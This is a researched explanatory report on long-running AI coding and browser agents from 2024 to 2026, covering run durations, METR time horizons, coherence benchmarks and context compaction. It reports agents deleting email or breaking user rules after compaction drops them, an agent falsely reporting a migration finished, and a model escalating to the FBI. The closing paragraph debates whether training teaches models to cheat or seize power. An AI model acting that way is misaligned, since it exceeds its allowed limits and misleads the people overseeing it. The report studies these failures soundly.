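# Long-running autonomous agent products and lengthening task durations, 2024 to 2026

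## What an agent run is and where it ends

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal, which a person types in as a request. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a file editor, or a web browser. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about these products, prefers almost the same definition, something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells agents that run on them, uses a narrower definition. *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps beforehand. The distinction matters for predicting how long an agent will work, because the model determines how many steps an agent takes, and often nobody can predict the number.

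Most agent products sold between 2024 and 2026 belong to one of three types. A terminal coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on the programmer's own machine. A cloud coding agent does the same work on a server, so it keeps running when the programmer closes the laptop. A browser or computer-use agent receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes, which lets it operate software made for people. These types overlap, since some products now come in both terminal and cloud versions.

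The earliest notable release was Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition. Wu (2024) announced it in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* on March 12, 2024, for customers on a waiting list. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a browser inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can affect. It resolved 13.86% of the issues that Cognition tried from SWE-bench, a test made up of real bug reports. Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a public beta on October 22, 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, but its score rose from 14.9% to 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps.

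OpenAI followed on January 23, 2025, with Operator, a browser agent for Pro subscribers in the United States (*Introducing Operator*, 2025), and folded it into ChatGPT that July. Anthropic then offered Claude Code, a coding agent for the terminal, as a limited research preview (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*), which Willison (2025) noted on his blog on February 24. OpenAI next released two coding agents under the name Codex. Codex CLI, for the terminal, appeared in April 2025, according to Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), and the cloud agent followed on May 16 (*Introducing Codex*, 2025). ForkLog reported that a cloud task then typically took between one and 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a later experiment in which Codex worked on a design tool for about 25 hours.

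### The agent loop

A language model alone only turns text into more text and cannot open a file or press a button. The software around it, which developers call the harness, does these things. The harness gives the model tools, feeds it results, and starts, restarts or stops it. In a glossary, Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

An Anthropic guide for developers illustrates the loop with a small repair. A programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of code and the tests are short programs that check it. The harness sends this request to the model with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the code and the tests, and the harness supplies both files. Next, the model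 requests an edit to the code and another run of the tests, and all three pass. Finally, the model returns a sentence reporting the fix. Because this response contains no tool request, the harness stops the loop and returns control to the programmer.

This stopping rule doesn't test whether the job is finished. Bolin describes the same rule in Codex, where the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message for the user, which may announce a finished job or ask a question. Unless someone gives the agent a check to run, a claim that the job is finished rests only on the model's word. The basic loop also has no time limit. Anthropic warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time, and it lets developers cap the number of passes or the money spent. A harness can also hold a tool request until a person approves it. If the person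 refuses, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result, and the loop continues.

A large job repeats the same loop many more times. OpenAI describes the loop for long work in Codex as planning, editing code, running tools such as tests, observing the results, repairing failures and updating the notes.

Memory is what runs out first. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, output included. In Codex each call to the model stands alone, so the harness sends the whole history again at every pass: the request, every tool call so far and every result. Suppose each pass adds 1,000 tokens. After 200 passes the history has reached 200,000 tokens, and the harness has sent

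1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens

in all. Bolin grants that the volume sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Caching, which reuses computation on the unchanged beginning of the text, keeps the model's own work close to proportional. It does nothing for the window, though. A model with a window of 200,000 tokens would be full at the 200th pass, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it next reports to its user. Products get past this limit by compaction: the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a shorter summary so that work can continue.

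### Turns, sessions, runs and episodes

A turn runs from when an agent starts working to when it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted by the user. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) times turns this way. By this definition the repair of auth.ts took one turn. Anthropic counts four in its developer guide, where a turn is a single pass through the loop. Three of the passes included tool requests, and the fourth produced the closing sentence. A developer who set a limit of two "turns" in that software, expecting two long stretches of work, would stop this repair before the agent had edited anything. Bolin and the Anthropic glossary both use the longer meaning, which is more useful for questions of supervision because the agent waits for a person when such a turn ends.

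A session is one continuous conversation or process with an agent and may contain many turns. Each new session in Claude Code starts with a fresh context window and no history from earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A user can also resume an old session and add to the same record, so a session can span a month but contain only one hour of work.

A run is all the work an agent does on one assigned task, across however many turns and sessions it takes. Its trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations during the run. Software records where turns and sessions begin and end, but it doesn't mark the end of a run, because the person who assigned the task decides when it is over. Runs are even harder for outsiders to identify. When Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models, it saw separate requests and had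 no reliable way to group them into sessions, let alone runs.

A run, or part of one, is unattended when no person approves or reviews actions as they happen. Duration doesn't matter, so the term covers three minutes of work while the user fetches coffee but not eight hours of work under constant approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model screens actions in place of the user, but the work is still unattended if no person is watching.

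Reinforcement learning has a stricter unit, the episode. In this kind of training, a model makes attempts, a procedure scores them, and the trainer adjusts the model towards what scored well. An episode is the series of actions whose outcome the procedure scores together. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the model behind the first cloud version of Codex. One result was that the model runs tests repeatedly until they pass. In a simple set-up, the trainer gives the model a broken program and decides in advance that the episode ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a step limit. The trainer then scores the answer and resets everything for the next attempt.

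The closest match in product use to a training episode is the run, though a run's end is more negotiable. The customer's files stay as the agent left them instead of being reset, the customer may ask for more work, and no score marks the end.

### One migration, counted four ways

Suppose a programmer has a routine job to do, moving her company's web application to a new version of its framework, which requires changes to hundreds of files. On Monday at 9:00 she gives the task to a coding agent on her computer. After 20 minutes the agent stops to ask which of two date formats to keep. She answers at 9:30, and the agent works until 15:30, when it reports that half of the application is ready. At 15:45 she tells it to continue, allows it to act without approvals and leaves for the day.

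At 01:45 her computer restarts for an update, which stops the agent. On Tuesday at 9:00 she opens a new session and points it to the progress notes the agent left in a file. At 17:00 the agent reports that the migration is complete. She finds that it skipped the payment pages, tells it so at 17:10, and has the finished work at 20:10. The harness compacts the conversation three times in the first session and twice in the second.

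| What one counts | Number | Longest single stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5 | 10 hours |
| Fillings of the context window | 7 | about 4 hours, if the window fills at a steady pace |
| Sessions | 2 | 16 hours 45 minutes |
| The whole assignment | 1 | 35 hours 10 minutes |

Every row in the table describes the same work. The longest figure includes 7 hours and 50 minutes when the agent did nothing, mostly after the restart. Some of the boundaries also depend on habit. If the programmer had reopened Monday's session on Tuesday, the table would show one 35-hour session, even though the agent would have done no more work.

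Published figures differ for similar reasons. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, while OpenAI's 25-hour figure comes from one experiment set up to test how long the model could keep going. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR put one Claude model's time horizon at nearly five hours, but Anthropic cautions that this figure measures the difficulty of the tasks. A person would need that long to do them, and the model may need far less time.

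The label "long-running" is no more exact. In *Long-running Agents*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) finds it applied to at least three things: a model that can reason through many dependent steps, a process that keeps executing for hours or days, and an agent whose memory and identity outlast any one task. He attributes the reasoning mostly to the quality of the model and the long execution mostly to the harness.

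The migration supports his point. The first four turns would have been a single turn of 24 hours and 20 minutes if the agent had chosen a date format itself and recorded the choice instead of stopping at 9:20, if the harness had answered the 15:30 progress report with an automatic instruction to continue, and if the agent had run on a server, where restarting the programmer's computer could not interrupt it. The model and the amount of work would have been the same. The programmer would have had three fewer chances to check on the agent, and the payment pages would still have been missing when it reported that it had finished.

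## Developers' claims of runs lasting hours or days

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with a customer's account of a long run. A manager at the online retailer Rakuten said the model had "coded autonomously for nearly seven hours" on a complex project, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* rounds this to seven hours and describes the job as a refactor (reorganising code without changing what it does) of open-source software. Over the next eighteen months, developers published mostly longer figures, and very few included evidence that outsiders could check.

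Replit, whose agent builds apps for people who may not write code themselves, announced Agent 3 that September. Replit (2025) put its limit at 200 minutes, "with Live Monitoring", but TestingCatalog described a test setting in which sessions could last 200 minutes or more. VKTR reported that earlier versions had run for between two and 20 minutes. In a promotional video, the company promised to remove the need for manual oversight. One customer wrote in the forum thread *Replit 3 latest teaser video* that he would not let the agent run that long without proof that it wouldn't empty his bank account.

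OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) followed days later and reported that GPT-5-Codex had worked for more than seven hours at a time during testing. Within two weeks, on September 29, Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, which states that the company had seen the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on unspecified complex tasks. Fortune (2025) added that the model had built an entire application with minimal oversight, and compared the 30 hours with seven for Opus 4. That comparison is unreliable because the seven-hour figure comes from one customer's job and the 30-hour figure from Anthropic's own observation.

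In November, OpenAI claimed in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) that the model had worked for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. OpenAI trimmed and sped up its video of the model refactoring Codex CLI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* pointed out that the company had shared no details of the workloads. In December, Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build* (2025) promised that agents from its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would work "for hours or days without constant intervention". AWS's product page, *Frontier agents*, omits "constant" and so promises work without any intervention.

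The longest claimed runs date from 2026. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5 in June, it said they could work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model. It gave no maximum but described a genomics project that took Mythos 5 more than a week. In August a group of Claude agents spent 11 days writing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic called the work largely autonomous. In September TechSpot relayed a report from the company Ramp that it had run Fable 5.1 for 38 hours on a machine-learning task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the successor on sale by November, again refers to "days".

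| Date | Developer and product | Stated duration | Task | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | About 7 hours | Open-source refactor at Rakuten | Customer's statement |
| Sept 2025 | Replit, Agent 3 | Up to 200 minutes | Building and testing apps | Product limit, no particular run |
| Sept 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5-Codex | Over 7 hours | "Large, complex tasks" | Company's statement about its tests |
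| Sept 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 30 hours | Unnamed; an application, according to Fortune | Company's statement and a customer's quotation |
| Nov 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Over 24 hours | Unnamed | Company's statement; shortened video of one refactor |
| Dec 2025 | Amazon, three AWS agents | "Hours or days" | Coding, security, outages | None |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Over a week | Genomics research | Summary of results, with a paper promised |
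| Aug 2026 | Anthropic, Claude agents | 11 days | Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Full proof and a daily timeline |
| Sept 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 hours | Machine-learning task at Ramp | Customer's statement, via TechSpot |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | "Days" | Loosely defined engineering work | Company's statement about its tests |

The Fermat proof is by far the best documented of these. Anyone can download it and have Lean check it, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records progress day by day from August 7. Lean can confirm only that the theorem follows from the axioms, so readers depend on Anthropic's word for how long the work took and how often a person stepped in. Many agents worked on the proof at once. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* counts dozens, and DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University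 laboratory whose members helped build the platform, explains that the software divided the proof into "missions" that people and agents could take on in parallel.

The other durations are plausible, since a developer can simply time a run. It is less certain what the agent achieved in that time and who helped it. "More than 30 hours" is also the maximum from an unknown number of attempts, so it does not show how long a typical run lasts. The same is true of the 25-hour design-tool experiment that OpenAI published later.

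OpenAI wrote in its November post that as Codex takes on longer tasks, it becomes "increasingly important" for developers to review the work before they use it. Developers who follow this advice shift their checking to the end of the run, when there is more to check.

### Four things that "hours" can mean

Elapsed time, the simplest measure, is the time from the start of a run to its end. It includes nights, waiting and idle machinery, and it depends on how fast the model produces text. Anthropic sells a faster mode of Fable 5.2 that runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed. If a 30-hour run consisted entirely of producing text, the fast mode could cut it to 12 hours without changing the work done.

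Most buyers probably take "autonomous" to mean working without human input, and the time an agent spends doing so can be far shorter than the elapsed time. The writer behind the newsletter Rift Dispatch had Fable 5 revise a 31-file course over two days, then reviewed the session transcripts. He had sent 21 messages, nearly all answers to the agent's questions. The agent's longest stretch without his input was 29 minutes, though an advertiser could truthfully call the work a two-day project.

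Tokens measure how much the model read and wrote. In the course revision, the model wrote 665,000 tokens. A long run can produce few tokens, because an agent that waits 50 minutes for a test to finish writes nothing in the meantime. Buyers might prefer shorter runs and fewer tokens when the results are similar. Samaa TV reported from the Fable 5 launch that, according to a testing partner, Fable 5 reached nearly the same result on a physics problem in 36 hours as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did in four days, with about a third of the reasoning tokens.

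The last quantity is how long the task would take a person. Stripe, a payments company, told Anthropic that Fable 5 had completed a migration across 50 million lines of code in one day, and that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. The one-day figure is elapsed time, but the two-month figure is an estimate, since no team did the migration by hand. Such estimates are easy to inflate because a team given the job might have written a program to do most of it.

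Parallel work complicates all of this. OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of agents in November 2026, and counted in "agent workdays" of eight hours' continuous work, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. By October each researcher was using 5.7 of these per calendar day, which comes to

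5.7 × 8 = 45.6 agent-hours

in a day of 24. No agent had to run overnight to produce that total. More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at times, so a few hours from each would do it.

### METR's time horizon

METR bases its time horizon on how long tasks take people. It assembles tasks, mostly in software, that a program or a person can mark as passed or failed. It then has people with the right skills do the tasks and records how long they take. It also gives each task to an AI agent several times, records how often the agent succeeds, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

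The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, and it can be written

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Take a model with a horizon of 12 hours and, for simplicity, a k of 1. It has a 50% chance on a task that takes a person 12 hours, an 80% chance on a three-hour task, and a 20% chance on one of 48 hours. A customer who needs the agent to be right four times out of five should therefore think of it as a three-hour model. METR publishes 80% horizons as well, for this reason.

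In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours, and in May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half, and estimating it requires many tasks that the model fails. Strong models pass most of the tasks in the set, so above 16 hours a small change in the assumptions can change the estimate substantially.

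A 30-hour run is therefore not the same as a 30-hour horizon. Suppose an agent has to find a fault in a program whose tests take 55 minutes. It makes a small change in five minutes, waits for the tests, and tries again if they fail. On the 30th attempt, after 30 hours, the tests pass. A programmer who knows the code could have found the fault in two hours, so the agent has spent 30 hours on a two-hour task.

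Suppose a second agent is given jobs that each take a skilled person 30 hours. It completes half of them correctly, so its horizon is 30 hours, but it never runs for more than 90 minutes on any job. Most customers would be better off with this agent, even though the first would give its developer a more impressive duration to advertise.

Published figures show the same gap. Anthropic claimed its 30-hour run in September 2025, but Opus 4.5, a stronger model it released two months later, had a time horizon of just over five hours. Unless one of these figures is badly wrong, they measure different things.

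OpenAI's November figures cover work that researchers delegated to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reported that agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Success was thus below one half on tasks much shorter than the horizons METR found for the best models of early 2026. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while research inside a company is messier. Success also varied widely between types of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that agents failed three quarters of the tasks that involved code for running models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which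 could account for part of the improvement since March. Even with these caveats, the figures are a reason to doubt that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of a person's job.

### Whether agents stay coherent

A long run is of little use if the agent loses track of its task. According to *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, earlier agents tended to become incoherent as their errors accumulated and their context windows filled. Researchers have built tests to detect this incoherence because the length of a run doesn't reveal it.

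Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench in February 2025. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Each step is easy, but the agent has to keep repeating them over a simulation that uses more than 20 million tokens. Over five simulations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its worst attempt ended with $476 and no sales. Models sometimes failed because, for example, they treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived and based later decisions on that mistake. In one attempt, the model decided to close the business and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link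 between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, which suggests that a larger window would not have prevented them.

Vending-Bench 2 followed in November 2025. It simulates a full year, adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and scores the agent on its final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with an average of $5,478, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the subject of the 30-hour claim, averaged $3,839. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about $8,018. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000. The newer models mostly stayed in business for the whole year, an improvement on earlier runs in which agents went bankrupt or wrote to the FBI, but they earned far less than that estimate.

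SlopCodeBench, which Gabriel Orlanski and colleagues published in March 2026, tests whether code gradually gets worse as an agent keeps extending it. Most coding tests give the agent a complete specification and grade the answer once. In this one, the agent writes a program and then extends its own code to meet a new requirement at each checkpoint. The benchmark has 20 problems and 93 checkpoints. None of the 11 models solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best fully solved only 17.2% of checkpoints. Redundant or duplicated code increased in about 90% of the runs, and in 80% the program's complexity became more concentrated in a few functions. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the initial code but didn't stop the decline.

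I would put more weight on this last result than on the vending machines, because it is closer to what customers buy. An agent that works on one program for 30 hours spends most of that time extending its own earlier code, and passing tests at hour 30 doesn't show whether anyone can still maintain the code. SlopCodeBench used models older than Fable 5, however, and users of the newer model report something different. Yusuke Kaji, who runs AI for business at Rakuten, says that with earlier models one wrong early assumption could ruin a run of five hours or a day. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, he says that Fable 5 notices its mistakes before he does, so he can sleep. Kaji is a customer quoted in Anthropic's own marketing, and he gives no failure rate.

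### Why duration became a selling point

Developers have mainly explained the appeal of long runs as the ability to delegate work. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Fortune at the Opus 4 launch that models were moving from "copilots", which assist a person, to agents that work on the person's behalf. GeekWire reported that Deepak Singh, a vice-president at AWS, said a customer could go to sleep and wake up to find a set of tasks done. Kaji gives the same reason as a customer. He used to break work into well-defined pieces, but now he hands over a whole task and runs several at once. Anthropic's profile of Cognition, the maker of Devin, describes cloud agents that run for hours as the company's founding bet.

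There is also some evidence of demand. Briefly's *New Claude 4 AI model refactored code for 7 hours straight* quotes an unattributed remark from the Claude 4 launch about a "really large wave" of agent applications. Amp, which sells a coding tool, replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in its most powerful mode and said that better long-horizon work had convinced it (Amp's *Fable 5.1*). Its modest example is a two-hour investigation of slow typing in a phone app, which ended with a video comparing the old and new versions, and Amp praised the proof that came with the work.

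Competition is harder to document as a motive. None of these companies said that it published a duration because a rival had, but journalists drew that conclusion. GeekWire called the AWS launch an attempt to leapfrog Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others, VentureBeat described it as a move in an intensifying contest, and The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is designed to tackle coding tasks* said that rivalry with OpenAI "seems" to drive Anthropic's rapid releases. Three developers announced record durations within three weeks of September 2025, which fits competition but fits equally well with the models having improved at about the same time, as they had. Replit also had investors to address, since it announced a $250 million funding round alongside Agent 3, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called ten times more autonomous.

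I suspect hours caught on as a measure largely because everyone understands them. A finance director can understand "it worked through the night" without explanation, but would learn little from a coding benchmark score. A run time is also easy to produce and nearly impossible for a competitor to refute.

In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, a vice-president at Gearset, a software company with its own agent, argues that autonomy is a poor measure of how well agents work. If a team that reviews ten changes now has 40 to review, he writes, the delay may only have moved to the review stage. Kaji is enthusiastic about agents but has run into the same problem. Rakuten's agents close issues roughly ten times faster than before, and the company's progress now depends on people with the judgment to approve the work.

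By November 2026 OpenAI's promotion had shifted toward efficiency. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with a claim of better results from fewer output tokens. But the company was still exploring longer runs. In August Wired reported that OpenAI was testing a "Persistent mode" for Codex, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). The agent would give itself follow-up tasks and continue across sessions until somebody put it to sleep, so its runs would have no advertised duration.

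## Continuing past the context window

Without compaction, an agent has to stop when its context window fills. Early users of Codex CLI compacted manually by typing /compact, which prompted the model to write a summary that replaced the earlier history, according to Bolin. Codex and most other coding agents now compact automatically, so an unattended run can continue after the window fills.

### How compaction works

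In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) traced context compaction through Codex's published code. When the token count passes a threshold, the harness sends the model the entire history with a fixed instruction to summarise it. The threshold is somewhat below the size of the window because the model must still be able to read the whole history. The summary then replaces the history, and the agent continues with its next step. Claude Code first tries measures that use less compute, such as shortening bulky tool outputs, before it asks for a summary.

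*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model's next input after compaction consists of the fixed instructions, the summary and the latest exchange word for word. Compaction removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and a model may keep different details each time it summarises the same history. The full record often stays in storage, but the agent no longer works from it.

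At the next compaction, the model summarises its earlier summary together with the newer work. A detail that the first summary left out can't reach the second unless the agent comes across it again. Going back to the full record each time would avoid this, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that with Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. The agent would have to repeat this for every request.

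Some harnesses put material back into the context after summarizing it. Claude Code re-reads the most recently modified files, up to five, but gives the model only the location of any file over 5,000 tokens. Rules that apply only to certain folders are summarized with everything else, so Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must last into the project's main instruction file, which Claude Code reloads.

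Users can't always check what a summary kept. In the variant that Bolin describes, OpenAI's servers return a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, calls this item opaque and not meant for people to interpret. A programmer who told the agent to leave the payment pages alone can't later read the encrypted item to check whether it still includes that instruction.

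### Resets and larger windows

Compaction keeps one session going, while a context reset ends the session and starts another whose only record of earlier work is the files that previous sessions left. Anthropic's harness for long projects uses context resets. A harness can also delete old tool results by a fixed rule, without summarizing them, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* treats as a separate technique.

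A larger window postpones the problem. When Anthropic made a one-million-token window generally available for two of its models, it promised customers they would no longer need "lossy summarization". Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* quotes a customer whose agent could use up 100,000 tokens on searches before compaction made "details vanish". But models also become less accurate as their input grows, even when it contains everything they need. Researchers call this context rot, and *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported drops in accuracy of 13.9% to 85%. This is why many agents compact well before the window is full. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on a recall test at one million tokens, which it said was the best result among leading models, but a model with that score can still miss details.

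An illustrative calculation shows how these choices interact. Suppose an agent has a window of 200,000 tokens, compacts only when the window is full, and writes summaries of 20,000 tokens. The first window holds 200,000 tokens of work. Each later one holds 180,000, because the summary takes up the rest. A job of 2 million tokens therefore needs ten compactions:

200,000 + 10 × 180,000 = 2,000,000

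Now suppose the user gave an instruction at the start, and each compaction keeps it with probability 0.98. If the compactions are independent and a lost instruction never returns, it survives all ten with probability

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one such instruction in five is gone by the end. The table repeats the calculation for an agent that compacts early to avoid context rot and for one with a million-token window.

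| Tokens at which the agent compacts | Compactions needed | Survival, if each keeps the instruction with probability 0.98 | Survival at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 24 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 200,000 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Compacting early protects the model's accuracy at each step but creates more chances to lose an instruction. Treating these chances as independent is crude, because once an instruction has its own line in a summary, later summaries will probably copy it, while a passing remark may be lost in the first summary.

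### What compaction loses

Codex displays a warning that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. Several research groups have tried to measure this effect, mostly by giving an agent a rule and checking whether it still follows the rule after a compaction.

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent tidied an email inbox after being told not to delete anything without the user's approval. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction at 100,000 tokens. After compaction, it made unauthorised deletions in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. When the user restated the rule immediately after compaction, the number fell to 13. A missing rule can't explain those 13 sessions, but perhaps the summaries made deletion look like work already under way.

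Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a similar test on seven models. Each received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a stretch of routine work, then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, no model complied with the request. After one compaction, the models complied 30% of the time. By comparison, models that had never received the rule complied 47% of the time.

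Chen also has good evidence that the missing text was the cause. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when he restored the rule to the same summary. In a test of three models, compaction did not weaken rules in the system message, the block of standing instructions that harnesses leave intact. When the same rules came from the user during the conversation, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Compaction also weakened company-specific rules far more than prohibitions that models learn in training, such as those on disclosing personal data. When a harness reinserted the rule after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations fell back to zero.

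These figures are probably too high for ordinary work, because Chen forced the summaries to be very short and always followed them with a forbidden request. When he varied the length, 88% of rules survived a 300-word summary, but only 23% survived a 15-word one. Even at 88%, a rule would have a 28% chance of surviving ten compactions, but commercial agents write summaries much longer than 300 words.

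*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports less alarming results. It tracked 269 instructions through coding sessions in the SWE-chat dataset. Summaries dropped 48 of them, and half of those never became relevant again. Among the instructions that did become relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). With so few violations, the difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 committed most of its violations before the first compaction, so compaction can't have caused those.

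The two sets of results are compatible. Summaries drop rules, and an agent later asked to do something a dropped rule forbade may well do it. Such requests are rare in most coding sessions. Someone who leaves an agent alone with email or a live database has more reason to worry than someone who asks for a refactor, because a single forbidden deletion can do serious harm.

Compaction can lose facts as well as rules. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the history of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that they would only ask whether particular items were on the list. Its answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for compactly testing whether an item is in a set, did far better at the same size as the summary. Few programmers need an agent to remember 15,000 items, but the test shows that a prose summary can keep much less information than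 would fit in the same space.

Much of what a summary loses may not matter if the agent can find it again. *You don't need long context* (2026) acknowledges that any fixed budget must eventually fail on some tasks, such as recalling every result in an endless series of coin tosses. But its experiments suggest that agents can complete long tasks without keeping the entire history in the window, and an agent could in principle look up old details when it needs them. This works better for facts than for rules, because an agent can notice that it is missing a test result and search for it, but has no reason to search for a prohibition it has forgotten.

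### Training models to work across windows

A harness can compact the history of any model, even one that never saw a summary of its own work during training, but OpenAI began to train for compaction. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the model behind the 24-hour claim, describes the model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows", working coherently over millions of tokens on a single task. In the launch announcement, OpenAI credited compaction with making possible complex refactors that had previously failed when the context window ran out. OpenAI ran all its published tests of the model with compaction on, so the scores don't show how much the new training contributed.

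GPT-5.2-Codex followed in December 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports "further improvements on long-horizon work through context compaction" and attributes part of the model's record score in professional hacking contests to compaction. OpenAI explained that the model could keep making progress "instead of collapsing when the window fills". Later models kept the feature. OpenAI's developer guide demonstrates it with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and the documentation of Vercel, a cloud company, demonstrates it with GPT-6 Astra. These examples show how to call compaction but don't describe any change in how OpenAI trained the models to use it.

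Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has published more detail. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush explain how the company trained its model, Composer. The model works on a coding task until its context reaches a set length. The harness then prompts it to write a summary, and it continues from that summary. This repeats several times if the task is hard. When the attempt ends, the trainer scores the result and applies that score to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. This makes the model more likely to write summaries that lead to success and less likely to write ones that leave out something essential.

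By Cursor's own measurements, this halved the error caused by compaction, compared with a carefully written summarising prompt, and cut the summaries from more than 5,000 tokens to about 1,000. In one case, Composer took 170 steps to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. A summary from partway through lists the goal, the faults already fixed, a remaining crash that occurred before the program drew a picture, and a plan to find out what triggered it. People can read this summary, unlike OpenAI's encrypted item.

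Cursor's method also lets a model learn from training episodes much longer than its context window.

### How long training episodes last

Developers publish little about how many hours a training episode takes. Cassano and Rush mention tasks that need hundreds of actions. Cursor separately trains Composer on customers' reactions to its edits. It usually receives those reactions within an hour, and it is preparing for agents that return to the user only every few hours.

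Episode length bears on a dispute about the goals that models acquire in training. Rohin Shah, who heads AI alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, discussed it in an interview published in June 2026 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Some researchers fear that faulty scoring will train models to deceive, and Shah agrees that this could easily happen. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score by the end of the episode, so a model trained on week-long episodes should, by default, learn to cheat for a high score within the week. Seizing power would help only with a goal that takes much longer to achieve, and Shah sees no strong reason to expect this kind of training to produce one.

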